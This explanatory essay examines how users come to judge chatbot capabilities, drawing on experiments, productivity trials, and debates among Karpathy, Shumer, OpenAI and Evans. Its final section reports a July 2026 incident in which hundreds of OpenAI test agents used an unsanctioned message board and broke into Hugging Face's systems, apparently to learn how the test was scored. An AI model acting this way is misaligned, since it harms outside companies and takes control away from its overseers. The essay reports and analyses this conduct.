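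Newer models also left questions unanswered less often. When early models could not answer a question, they often produced something that was plainly not an answer. This alerted the user to the failure, although it was hardly a sign of caution. Models with further training in following instructions tended to give a plausible wrong answer instead, and GPT-4 almost always gave some answer.

In a second study, participants judged whether models' answers were correct, and they often accepted wrong ones. The only exceptions were easy sums and many of the anagrams, where they rarely did. Anyone can check an anagram by comparing the letters, but they would need an atlas to check which city within 98 km of Altea has the most people. Most participants were not experts, so specialists might catch more errors in their own fields.

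### Beliefs that carry over to the next task

People now use the same chatbot to correct an essay and plan a holiday. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tested whether what users conclude about an assistant from one task affects what they expect of it in the next. The 240 participants, all American adults, worked with a simulated AI assistant on ten questions in each of three tasks, in random order. The researchers scripted the assistant to be right 30% of the time when looking for grammatical errors, 60% when planning a day trip and 90% when answering questions about pictures.

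For each question, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, and estimated the AI's chance of being right next time. Participants with more confidence in the AI let it answer more questions.

Participants who ended one task with a belief 10 points higher began the next with a belief 3 to 4 points higher. Part of this might reflect personality, because people who generally trust machines may give higher figures throughout. But the AI's accuracy in the previous task also predicted participants' starting beliefs in the next, as long as the analysis left out their earlier stated beliefs. Since the task order was random, this suggests experience of one task affected expectations for the next.

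Biswas and colleagues treat any such carry-over as irrational because the tasks are unrelated, but that standard seems too strict. Ilić and Gignac found that models which do well on one test tend to do well on others, so someone who doesn't know how good a system is can learn a little about its travel planning from its grammar. People make a mistake when they expect too close a connection. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) gives better evidence of this mistake, because its participants expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated even after seeing evidence that they weren't.

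Within each task, participants changed their beliefs in the right direction but only about half as much as they should have. The researchers calculated the correct change from participants' own statements about how much one right or wrong answer would affect them. Suppose someone thinks the AI is right 70% of the time and holds this belief as firmly as if they had seen it get 7 out of 10 questions right. After one wrong answer, their estimate should fall to 7 out of 11, or about 64%. Participants would typically have lowered it only to about 67%.

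This is compatible with Raux's remark that people overreact, because the two experiments compare different things. Biswas and colleagues measured how far beliefs moved after any right or wrong answer, whereas Dreyfuss and Raux compared reactions to easy and hard problems. A user can be slow to change their mind in general and still give a silly mistake too much weight relative to other mistakes.

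### What newer models might change

Vafa and colleagues, Dreyfuss and Raux, and Zhou and colleagues tested old models (from 2023 or earlier), and Biswas and colleagues used no real model. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that models using external tools or advanced reasoning techniques may behave differently.

In a later online document, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues collected dozens of examples of the same faults in models from 2024, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These show that the faults persisted, but selected examples can't show how common they were.

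Some evidence also suggests that people judged a newer model by human standards. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted the choices that GPT-4o would make on a person's behalf. On average, their predictions were closer to people's actual choices than to GPT-4o's. This supports the idea of projection, but it doesn't replicate the mathematics experiment because it tested choices rather than correct answers.

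People's habits of judgement probably change more slowly than models do. How far those habits mislead them depends on which tasks a particular model fails. In Golsefid's tests, for example, o4-mini usually calculated with an impossible number of kiwis. A user who had seen it solve ordinary word problems would have had little reason to expect this.

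## What long use teaches people about a chatbot

People in those experiments judged a model from a few answers, or a few dozen at most. Someone who uses a chatbot every day for a year sees thousands. Long use might therefore correct wrong impressions and teach people with no technical training what a model can't do. Months of using LaMDA did not correct Blake Lemoine's impression of it, but he mostly gathered more of the same kind of evidence.

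### How use could expose a limit

The most direct way to test a chatbot is to ask about a subject one already knows. A highway engineer who asks about road salt can tell a good explanation from a plausible but bad one, and if the chatbot gets her own field wrong, she has a reason to distrust it in others. This test works as well on the models of 2026 as on older ones, with or without memory.

But most people use chatbots for something else. Rainie (2025), in *Close encounters of the AI kind*, reported an Elon University survey of 500 people, representative of American LLM users. Of these, 51% said they mainly used LLMs for informal learning, and only 24% mainly for work. People who are still learning a subject will find it hard to notice a chatbot's mistakes about it.

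Mistakes are also harder to find in better models. If a model gets one answer in five wrong, a user who checks ten answers has an 89% chance of catching at least one mistake. If it gets one in fifty wrong, the chance is 18%.

Users can check a chatbot by rewording a question, even if they don't know the subject. If it names one city as the largest near Altea, and a different one when the question is reworded, at least one answer is wrong. Zhou and colleagues found that older models often answered one wording correctly and another incorrectly, while o4-mini's scores held up well when Golsefid added irrelevant sentences to the questions. The check is less useful when the model has its earlier answer in its input, because it can repeat that answer, so the user has to start a new conversation with memory switched off.

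Users of earlier chatbots might correct a mistake on Monday, meet it again on Tuesday, and so discover by accident that the model did not learn from them. Many chatbots now carry information from one conversation to the next. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple way of doing this, used in an experiment at Google DeepMind. After each day's conversation, a language model summarised what the user had said and merged this with the summaries from previous days. The researchers then put the result into the instructions for the next conversation, without changing the chatbot's network.

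Suppose a user tells such a chatbot that the local road crews switch from salt to sand in extreme cold. The next day it mentions sand because the correction is in its summary of the earlier conversation, and the user concludes that it has learned something. It will still give everyone else the old answer, and would give it to this user too if the summary omitted the point. Akbulut and colleagues also instructed the model not to say that it had a summary, so participants had no direct way to see what it had kept. The failure to retain corrections used to be the easiest limit for an ordinary user to notice, but memory can now hide it.

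Long tasks can expose a chatbot's limits because mistakes accumulate. If a model has a 99% chance of getting each step right and nothing corrects its mistakes, it succeeds at a 10-step task about 90% of the time and a 100-step task only 37% of the time. A model with a 99.9% chance per step succeeds at the 100-step task 90% of the time, and its success rate drops to 37% at about 1,000 steps. These figures are rough, since agents can notice and fix some of their own mistakes, but they show why a user with short requests could hardly tell the two models apart. In Rainie's survey, 68% of users had looked up quick facts with an LLM, but only 23% had used one to write or check computer code, where long tasks are more common.

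### Recognising AI writing

People who read a lot of AI-generated text also start to notice recurring phrases. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) provide good evidence for this in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*. They collected 150 non-fiction articles from eight American publications, including the *New York Times* and *National Geographic*, and had language models write another 150 with the same titles and subtitles. Freelancers read the articles, decided whether a person or a model had written each one, and explained their decisions. They never learned whether they were right.

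Four of the freelancers did not use LLMs for writing. On the first 60 articles, they identified 57% of the AI-generated ones but also labelled about 52% of the human ones as AI. Their verdict of "AI" was therefore almost worthless as evidence, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.1, yet they rated their certainty at 4 out of 5 on average. The five who often used LLMs for writing or editing identified 93% of the AI articles and mislabelled only about 4% of the human ones, a ratio of more than 20.

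These five frequent users then judged all 300 articles, and their majority vote was wrong about one. The later sets included text from other models, text paraphrased by a model, and text from OpenAI's o1-pro, which was instructed to avoid the signs the five had said they looked for. The table shows the share of AI-generated articles identified by the majority and by two of the five.

| AI-generated articles | Majority of five | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 |
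|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 100% | 87% | 93% |
| o1-pro | 97% | 90% | 17% |
| o1-pro, told to avoid the signs | 100% | 87% | 0% |

The frequent users relied mostly on style. They mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations, including words common in AI writing such as "crucial" and "testament", and sentence structure in 36%. One had noticed that models often use certain names, and 63% of the GPT-4o articles and 70% of the Claude articles contained an Emily or a Sarah. The other group wrongly took any unusual word as a sign of AI and expected people to write more grammatically than models, when the reverse is true.

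None of this shows what a model cannot do. Recognising AI writing from the word "testament" does not tell a reader whether the model can add a column of figures or keep to a budget when planning a trip. Russell and colleagues did not examine whether the articles were accurate. A frequent user could identify an article as AI-generated and still believe the false statements in it.

Even this knowledge of style may not carry over to a new model. Annotator 3 never mentioned formality in the second and third sets of articles. In the set with o1-pro's articles, which often used contractions and colloquial phrases, this annotator mentioned formality in two thirds of explanations and relied too much on informal wording as a sign of a human writer. In the last set, this annotator attributed every AI-generated article to a person.

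The experiment also compared different people, so it can't establish that using LLMs produced the skill. Russell and colleagues began with five freelancers, found that one who edited AI-generated text every day was almost perfect, and then recruited four more with similar backgrounds. All four did about as well, so the first was probably not a fluke. But people who edit text for a living may have been unusually observant readers before they used a chatbot. Frequent chatbot use did not predict accuracy in Jones and Bergen's Turing tests, perhaps because messages of up to 300 characters contain fewer stylistic clues than an article.

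### Why heavy and light users differ

In Rainie's January 2025 survey, 49% of LLM users said the models they used were smarter than themselves, including 26% who said "a lot smarter". Another 18% thought the models were about equally smart, and the remaining third thought them less smart or didn't know. Users with college degrees were more likely than others to consider the models a lot less smart.

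These answers do not show that half of users were mistaken, because a chatbot can recall far more facts than any one person, and the question let people decide what "smarter" meant. They also do not show how using LLMs changes people's opinions, because everyone answered only once. Many had little experience, since 48% used LLMs less often than several times a week and 27% described themselves as not skilled at all.

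Some users had evidently encountered the limits of LLMs. When asked about harms, 23% said they had made a significant mistake or a bad decision by relying on information from an LLM. The true share could be higher, because people can report only the mistakes they discovered.

Comparing heavy users with light ones would not show what people learn from long use, because the two groups may have held different views from the start. In a hypothetical example, 50 of 100 new users think a chatbot is intelligent and 50 do not. A year later, all 50 admirers still use it every day, but 25 of the sceptics have stopped. The share of users who think it intelligent has risen from 50% to 67%, although nobody has changed their mind. The share could fall in the same way if admirers lost interest and sceptics had to keep using the chatbot at work. To find out what people learn, researchers have to question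 the same people repeatedly.

### The same people over days and weeks

Akbulut and colleagues did this with 992 people recruited through Prolific. On five consecutive days, each participant spent 15 to 20 minutes discussing personal relationships with a chatbot, on topics such as setting boundaries or planning a difficult conversation. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three versions:

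- a version that kept nothing from previous days
- a version that received the summaries of earlier conversations
- a version that received a description of the user, based on a long questionnaire that all participants had completed beforehand

After each conversation, participants answered questions rating the chatbot, including one about how competent it was. The table gives the average change from one day to the next, in standard deviations.

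| Rating | Change per session |
|---|---|
| Closeness to the chatbot | +0.19 |
| Competence | +0.15 |
| Usefulness | +0.12 |
| Willingness to act on its advice | +0.08 |
| Appropriateness of its behaviour | 0.00 |

At that rate, rated competence rose by about 0.6 standard deviations between the first and the fifth day. The researchers measured this change against the variation that remained after they had allowed for differences between people, so it would look smaller against the full spread of opinions. The rise was still clearly more than chance, and it was much the same in all three groups.

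The group whose chatbot kept nothing is the most informative. Their chatbot could not have learned about them over time, so something else must have raised their ratings. Perhaps they became better at asking for advice, or grew used to the chatbot. If everyone received the topics in the order the paper lists them, the later ones may also have suited the chatbot better, since planning a particular conversation is more concrete than describing an ideal relationship. Participants' ratings of appropriateness did not change, so they were not just giving higher marks for everything.

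Participants' opinion of the chatbot went up over five days of conversations about relationships, but nobody measured how good its advice was, so their ratings may have become more or less accurate. Relationship advice seldom has a right answer that a user can look up, and its results may not appear for months, so participants had almost no chance to catch the chatbot in a mistake.

Two other studies followed people for longer, but mainly measured how humanlike a chatbot seemed to them. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) had some participants talk to Replika, a companion chatbot, for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks, while others played word games. Each week, participants rated how far they agreed with statements such as "The Replika chatbot has consciousness of itself".

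Among the 78 people who completed the chatbot part of the study, those who most wanted company on the first day, before they had used Replika, later attributed more humanlike qualities to it. This correlation was 0.34 after one week and 0.38 after three, so it did not weaken with two more weeks of conversation. Loneliness, which the researchers measured separately, had no such effect. Participants' existing beliefs about AI also helped to predict how humanlike they would find Replika.

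In *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), Hwang, Li and colleagues studied 110 people who already had an AI companion. Once a week for four weeks, participants talked to a plain chatbot called Study Bot and described how it seemed to them, including how far it could think and plan. Their descriptions of Study Bot at first differed from those of their own companions, but the two had begun to converge by the third week.

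Participants' views of their own companions strongly predicted what they thought of Study Bot, even though everyone was judging the same Study Bot. This counts against the explanation that the descriptions converged because the chatbots really were alike. More experience made participants' judgements depend more on what they already believed, so two people with different companions could talk to Study Bot for weeks and come to different conclusions about it.

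### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

Programmers have a much better chance of learning what a model can do, because code that doesn't work usually fails visibly. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested whether experienced developers could tell how much AI helped them.

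Sixteen developers took part, each working on a large software project that they had contributed to for five years on average. They listed real jobs that the project needed, such as fixing a fault or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. For each job, the equivalent of a coin toss then decided whether they could use AI. If they could, they mostly used Cursor, a program for editing code, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The effect of AI is

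S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

so a negative number means that AI saved time. The researchers adjusted the comparison for how hard the developers had expected each job to be.

Over 246 jobs, developers took 19% longer when they used AI, so a job that took 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it. They had forecast 76 minutes, and after the study they still believed it had taken 80. Their estimate had moved only 4 of the 43 minutes towards the true figure. Specialists in economics and machine learning who had not taken part predicted even larger savings than the developers did.

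The study had only 16 developers, so its estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% more time when using AI. Every value in that interval is a slowdown, which contradicts the belief that AI had cut the time by 20%. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to other kinds of work, since these developers knew their projects exceptionally well and needed little help.

The developers could easily miss the slowdown because they did each job only once, so they couldn't compare their time with AI to their time on the same job without it. Each did about eight jobs with AI and eight without, and the jobs varied in difficulty, so a 19% difference would not have stood out. Other programmers usually reviewed the code for quality, but this gave the developers no feedback on whether AI had saved them time.

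In August 2025 METR began a second experiment with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported that the returning developers now finished jobs in 18% less time with AI than without it, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference to either group's speed.

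METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who took part admitted holding back jobs for the same reason. One avoided submitting jobs that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Developers who ran several AI agents at once had trouble saying how long each job had taken.

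METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier. If so, a developer who believed throughout that AI saved a fifth of their time could have been wrong in early 2025 and about right a year later without learning anything, because the tools had improved.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and company founders, between February and April 2026. It asked how much faster AI made them and, separately, how much more valuable it made their work, because people may use AI to quickly produce things that nobody much needs. The median answers were three times as fast and, depending on the wording of the question, between 1.4 and 2 times as valuable.

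People who used AI more, or had more experience with AI tools, reported larger gains in value. Their reports may well be accurate, either because practice helps or because people who benefit from AI use it more. They could also have been more enthusiastic from the start, like the admirers in the example of the 100 users. A one-time survey can't separate these explanations. About 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample may not be typical.

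METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group. They may do work that AI helps with less, but METR tentatively favours the explanation that they knew about the earlier trial and lowered their estimates because of it, though they may have lowered them too far. If METR is right, its staff corrected their beliefs because of a published measurement, which their own use of AI had not led them to do.

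Some of the largest reported gains also appear to be exaggerated. METR looked closely at seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect the published work of two, and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

### What users need in order to learn

People learn about a chatbot from long use only if they can check its answers and do so, which matters more than how many hours they spend using it. A programmer who runs the chatbot's code quickly finds out whether it works. Someone who asks for relationship advice may never find out whether it was good, and a student who copies an explanation into an essay learns of a mistake only if a teacher marks it.

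Users also need feedback on the specific question they want answered. The developers in METR's first trial had plenty of feedback on whether their code was good, and it may have taught them a great deal about which jobs the model could do. To learn whether AI saved time, they would have needed to compare similar jobs done with and without it. A user can make a rough comparison by tossing a coin before each of several dozen similar jobs, using AI only if it lands heads, and recording how long each job takes. Few people will go to that trouble, but an employer that pays for AI tools might.

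Measuring a chatbot's accuracy takes more answers than people may expect. Someone who checks 100 answers about tax law and finds 90 correct can conclude only that the chatbot's accuracy on such questions is probably between 83% and 94%, and the result applies only to tax law. Because chatbots have uneven abilities, a person who uses one only for writing emails can go years without learning whether it can plan a journey or interpret a contract. To learn about its limits in general, they would have to give it varied tasks, including some they expect it to fail.

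Finally, the model has to stay the same long enough. A company can replace the model behind a chatbot without changing the chatbot's name, and users who rely on what they know about the old model may then overestimate or underestimate the new one. Annotator 3 identified at least 87% of the AI-generated articles in each set from the earlier models, but only 17% of those from o1-pro. Users who keep a list of questions the old model got wrong can try them on the new one in a few minutes, but those who remember only that chatbots are bad at arithmetic have no reason to check again and may believe it long after it stops being true.

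## Karpathy's 2026 account of two groups of users

In April 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a member of OpenAI's founding team who later led AI work at Tesla, explained in a post why people disagree so much about what AI can do. He thought many people had tried the free version of ChatGPT in the previous year and still judged AI by its odd mistakes and invented facts. A second group paid for coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code and used them professionally in programming, mathematics or research. They could watch an agent edit files, run a program, read the errors and try again, and found the year's progress staggering.

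Karpathy calls the result "a growing gap in understanding of AI capability", as quoted in Axios' *The three realities of AI*. He belongs to the second group, and told a podcast that he spent 16 hours a day giving commands to groups of agents. Axios adds a third group, people who understand AI and want nothing to do with it, so someone can oppose AI without underestimating it.

### Why coding improved more than advice

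Karpathy attributed the disagreement partly to old and free models and partly to what people used AI for. He thought even someone who paid $200 a month would miss most of the recent progress if they used AI for searching, writing and advice, because the largest gains were in technical work.

One cause is how developers train models. Suppose a model writes 50 repairs for a faulty program. A computer can run each one against a set of tests, and the training program makes the successful repairs more probable. No person has to read them, so developers can repeat this with huge numbers of problems. If the model instead writes 50 letters to a difficult landlord, no test can pick out the best one. Developers need people or another model to judge the letters, which is slower and less dependable.

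The other cause Karpathy gives is commercial. Businesses pay well for programming, so AI companies put more effort into it than into everyday questions. Together, these causes would help explain models' jagged abilities.

A later result fits his account. Clubic's *GPT‑6 pour tous* reports that in October 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 models for everyday chat scored only 1.5 to 2.4 points higher than their predecessors on the company's own test of web search. But one internal test is weak evidence, and scores can also rise slowly because earlier models were already close to the maximum.

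### The car wash question

Karpathy's example of an everyday failure came from viral videos in which people asked ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode whether to drive or walk to the car wash. The chatbot got it wrong. The right answer is to drive, even if the car wash is close enough to walk to, because the car has to be there to be washed.

Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that the voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model than many users would expect. When asked, it gave April 2024 as its knowledge cutoff, which suggested a GPT-4o-era model. A model's answer about itself is weak evidence, but Karpathy also thought OpenAI had neglected the voice mode.

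However, the model's age is not a full explanation. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question in text, 20 times for each set of instructions. In this version, the car wash was 100 metres away. A follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), used the newer Sonnet 4.6. Some of the instructions told the model to set out the situation, task, action and result before answering, a method called STAR.

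| Model | Instructions | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | None | 0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | STAR | 85% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | STAR | 100% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | STAR within two longer sets of instructions | 0% and 30% |

STAR probably helps because it makes the model state that the task is to wash the car before considering the distance. The models could evidently work out that the car had to be at the car wash, but usually didn't do so unprompted. The results also show that a chatbot's answers can depend on instructions that a company has added and that users normally can't read.

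*The Model Says Walk* (2026) varied the distance and compared the car wash with a trip to a coffee shop. At 100 metres, six of the seven models recommended walking to the car wash. As the distance grew, all seven favoured driving more strongly, just as they did for the coffee shop. The need for the car had some effect on their answers, but only as one consideration among several, when it should have decided the answer at any distance. This was true even of GPT-OSS-120B, the model that correctly recommended driving, so its correct answer was weaker evidence of understanding than it appeared.

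Stronger models make similar mistakes. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, wrote 1,145 requests that are impossible to carry out but include numbers that could be used in a calculation, such as plans to carry water in a slotted spoon or refuel an electric car at a petrol station. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, pointed out the problem and declined to make a plan 54.8% of the time. GPT-5.5 did so 45.5% of the time, and eight of the models scored below 30%. These scores show that paying for a better model would not have eliminated the mistakes, but they don't show how often such mistakes happen in ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues deliberately kept requests that a strong model had already failed.

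### What the coding agents could do

Karpathy contrasted the car wash example with Codex, which he said could work for an hour and coherently restructure all the code in a piece of software. This takes much longer than answering a question, and a system that often made mistakes without correcting them could not finish it. But he did not name a project that other people could inspect.

METR's second trial with developers, from about the same time, found only modest time savings, which could have been due to chance. But the developers kept some jobs out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI, so it may have missed the kind of success that most impressed Karpathy's second group.

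### Who uses which model

Most people who use ChatGPT do not pay for it. The Decoder's *Only 5 percent of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users pay* puts the paying share at 5% for early 2026. In February, according to Search Engine Land, OpenAI reported more than 50 million consumer subscribers and more than 9 million paying business users, together about 7% of its 900 million weekly users. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) reported that by December ChatGPT had more than 100 million paying consumer and business users out of more than 1.2 billion, or about 8%.

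Free users did not stay on one old model throughout 2026. In August OpenAI gave them unlimited text chats, though PYMNTS's *OpenAI Drops ChatGPT Limits for Free Users and Upgrades Paid Tiers* (2026) notes that it reserved a new option with more reliable answers for subscribers to its Plus and Pro plans. In October it brought GPT-6 to everyone's chats. OKdiario's *ChatGPT ya está llevando GPT-6 gratis a todos* (2026) describes who received which version:

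| Users | Model in ordinary chat |
|---|---|
| Free plan, and the cheap Go plan | GPT-6 Luna |
| Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans | GPT-6 Sol |
| People using the "Pro" reasoning option | GPT-6 Astra |

Free users therefore had a model of the newest generation, but the smallest of the three. According to Clubic, the paid model scored about 12 points higher than the free one on OpenAI's web search test, a far larger difference than either model gained over its predecessor. A free user could have tried GPT-6 and still know little about what Astra could do.

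Figures on agents are scarcer. Mr Branding's *OpenAI Reports 900M Weekly ChatGPT Users, 50M Subscribers, 9M Paying Business Users* (2026), which relays an OpenAI announcement, reports that Codex had 1.6 million weekly users in February. That is fewer than 2 for every 1,000 weekly users of ChatGPT. The share of people who used any agent was higher, because this count excludes other companies' agents, such as Claude Code, but agent users were probably still not typical. OpenAI's personal agents, called dots, were still available only on paid plans in December.

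### Shumer's essay

Two months before Karpathy's post, the entrepreneur Matt Shumer made a similar argument in an essay that spread much further. According to Om.co's *Living in the Petri Dish of the Future* (2026), the essay got over 75 million views on X within days, though probably not many of those people read all of it. In *Something big is happening in AI*, the version that Fortune published, Shumer (2026) called the gap between public perception and reality enormous, and dangerous because it kept people from preparing. He compared judging AI by the free version of ChatGPT to judging smartphones by a flip phone.

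Shumer wrote that he could describe an app in plain English, leave for four hours and return to find it finished. The agent had opened the app, clicked its buttons and made corrections. He expected people in law, finance, medicine and other fields to have the same experience within about one to five years.

He also claimed that the free version was "over a year behind" what paying users had, but gave no source. The claim fits Willison's report on the voice mode. It no longer fitted text chat in October, when free users got their GPT-6 model a day after paying users got theirs.

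The essay is weakest where it generalises from programming to everything else. Shumer wrote that AI "gets better at everything simultaneously", whereas Karpathy gave reasons to expect uneven progress. A computer can test whether an app opens and its buttons work, but it can't test in the same way whether a contract will protect a client in five years. Shumer's main evidence from law was that the managing partner of a large firm had told him AI was like having a team of associates.

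Pedro Pavón objected in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay* that Shumer's evidence was almost entirely personal. Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI*, accepted that AI could do complex, time-consuming tasks at record speed, but called Shumer's other conclusions irresponsible. Even if these objections are right, Shumer may have described his own work accurately. Programmers who judge AI's ability in law from their experience with programming are making much the same inference as the people in Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment, who saw ChatGPT solve a hard problem and then overestimated how well it would do on other problems.

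Shumer also had an interest in being believed. He runs OthersideAI, which makes the writing tool HyperWrite, and he invests in AI. The essay advises readers to pay for a chatbot and to follow him for news of the best models. These interests matter more when readers have to rely on the writer's own account.

### OpenAI's capability overhang and Evans's reply

OpenAI calls the gap a "capability overhang", which *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) defines as the difference between what AI tools can do and how typical users are using them. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026), published the same month, defines it by the value that people, businesses and countries get from AI. Neither definition is about what users believe AI can do. For example, a user may know that an agent can write software but have no software to write.

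OpenAI estimated the gap by counting the tokens its models produced while reasoning for subscribers to the $20 Plus plan. A user at the 95th percentile used seven times as many as the median user, and almost three times as many per message. Since everyone had the same plan, lack of access does not explain the difference. Even on the Enterprise plan, which employers buy for their staff, 14% of active users had never used reasoning and 19% had never used data analysis.

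The sevenfold difference is a poor measure of wasted ability. The heaviest users of almost any product use it several times as much as typical ones, and some questions don't need much reasoning. OpenAI acknowledges that its measure is an imperfect proxy and doesn't capture the upper limit of what AI can do. It also cites a survey in which workers who used more advanced features reported saving more time, although METR's first trial showed that people can be badly wrong about how much time they save. heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* notes that more use would primarily benefit OpenAI, which the company's report does not mention.

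In *How will OpenAI compete?*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans explained light use differently. He suspected that talk of a "capability gap" was a way to avoid admitting that ChatGPT lacked clear product-market fit, meaning that it did not meet a need strong enough to keep people using it. OpenAI's figures showed that 80% of users sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, or fewer than three a day. Evans argued that people who can't think of anything to do with ChatGPT this week won't necessarily find a use for it when the model improves. They may not know what to type on a blank screen, or a chatbot may be the wrong product for what they need.

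Evans's argument is about usefulness, so it does not contradict Karpathy's claim about what the best systems can do. A system can be very capable even if most people use it only for simple tasks. Evans's argument does make it harder to blame light use on ignorance alone. He also accepts that better models might lead people to use ChatGPT more, so his explanation and OpenAI's could each be right about different users.

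### What each group has evidence of

Someone whose phone tells them to walk to the car wash has good evidence that the product gives careless advice about errands, but they would be wrong to conclude that no AI system can restructure a large program. A programmer who has watched an agent do so has good evidence about the best systems in a field where computers can check the work. They have little evidence about those systems' legal advice or about the free chatbot a neighbour uses.

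When the free version fails, how far a user should lower their opinion of the best system depends on how often the two fail together. For example, a user might think there is a 50% chance that the best system can do a certain job. Suppose the free version would fail 60% of the time if the best system can do the job, and 95% of the time if it can't. One failure by the free version should then lower the user's estimate from 50% to 39%. If the user had tried the best system instead, and a capable system would fail only 10% of the time, one failure should have lowered the estimate to about 10%.

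A weaker model's success is usually better evidence about a stronger model than its failure is. If Luna can explain a tax form, Astra probably can too, but if Luna fails, Astra might still succeed. There are exceptions because models' abilities are jagged. In Golsefid's tests, the weakest model was the best at objecting to a negative number of kiwis.

Wu and colleagues also found mistakes in strong models, so a free user who expects AI to make silly mistakes may be right about stronger models too. The user could check this by asking a better model the same question several times, in a new conversation each time. A programmer who wants to know whether an agent is as good at law as at coding needs a lawyer to check its work.

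## The July 2026 agent incident and public views of AI risk

People often judge how dangerous a chatbot is by how intelligent it seems. They commonly argue either that it talks like a person, so it may take over, or that it makes silly mistakes, so it can't be dangerous. A user could reach the first conclusion after a long talk about the chatbot's supposed hopes and fears, and the second after it recommends walking to the car wash.

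Both arguments use a conversation to judge a system's overall intelligence, then use that judgement to decide how dangerous it is. Both steps are weak. A short chat reveals little about the system's other abilities, and the harm it can do also depends on what it is connected to, how many copies are running and how quickly it is changing.

### What the two arguments leave out

Causing harm usually takes a particular ability, such as skill with software to break into a computer or skill with people to talk someone out of their savings. Since models have jagged abilities, a system can have one of these without most others. A chatbot that talks fluently may therefore be unable to plan and carry out a seizure of power, and one that blunders on a question about a car wash may still be able to find a flaw in a company's software.

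The harm an AI system can do depends as much on its access to tools as on its ability. If a chatbot without tools writes a command that would delete a company's files, nothing happens unless someone runs it. An agent built on the same model can run the command itself, and the damage then depends on which machines it can reach. A chatbot without tools can still do harm, but only through the people who read its answers.

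A company can also run many copies of a model at once. Suppose a single attempt at a break-in has a 0.1% chance of success. One agent that tries once will almost certainly fail, but with 700 independent attempts the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.999^700 ≈ 50%

Copies of a model have the same weaknesses, so their attempts are not independent, and the chance that at least one succeeds could be lower than if they were. It could also be higher if the copies share what they have tried. A success rate of 1 in 1,000 would make an assistant useless, but it could be enough for an intruder, which may need to succeed only once.

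Models also improve, so a mistake that reassures people today may not occur in later models. In 2026 the best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from almost zero to well over half in less than six months. Dangerous abilities may not all improve as fast, but gains like this make past failures a poor guide to future risks.

Finally, the chatbot a person has tried may not be the system that poses the risk. Most people use free products, which is partly why Karpathy's two groups of users disagreed. Companies also test models that outsiders cannot use.

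### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, during testing, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models online. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, neither company knew about the break-in at first.

The break-in at Hugging Face shows that AI systems can do harm before people agree on whether they are generally intelligent. Chen and colleagues would probably credit such models with general intelligence, but Marcus and his co-authors, who replied to them in *Nature*, would not.

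The July 2026 incident is weak evidence that the agents had general intelligence. A computer can often check whether an attack worked, so developers can train models for this kind of task much as they do for programming, and success at it is little evidence of a model's ability in law or medicine. The incident also fell far short of a takeover, because breaking into one company's systems is much easier than keeping control of them once people notice and start switching machines off.

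In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport explains the incident in mundane terms. He describes an agent as a fairly simple program that runs in a loop. It sends a prompt to a language model asking what to do next, carries out the answer and adds the result to the next prompt. After many rounds the prompt becomes long and cluttered, so the program may hand one step to a second loop, which starts with a fresh prompt and reports back. In Newport's view, a "swarm" of agents was mostly a way of keeping prompts short.

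He corrected part of this on 1 September, after reading METR's report on the incident. OpenAI had been running hundreds of independent loops on the same servers, rather than a few loops that each managed helpers. METR found that about 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the agents had attacked mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked.

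Newport's other main objection was to OpenAI's use of the text its model produced while reasoning. One passage read, "This is wild, multi-agent coordination, clearly infrastructure hacking. We should not." Newport argues that such text does not necessarily reflect how a model reached its answer. He adds that models are trained on many stories about rebellious machines, and that telling a model in a prompt that it is an AI makes it more likely to write in the style of those stories. The same doubts applied to LaMDA's statements about fear.

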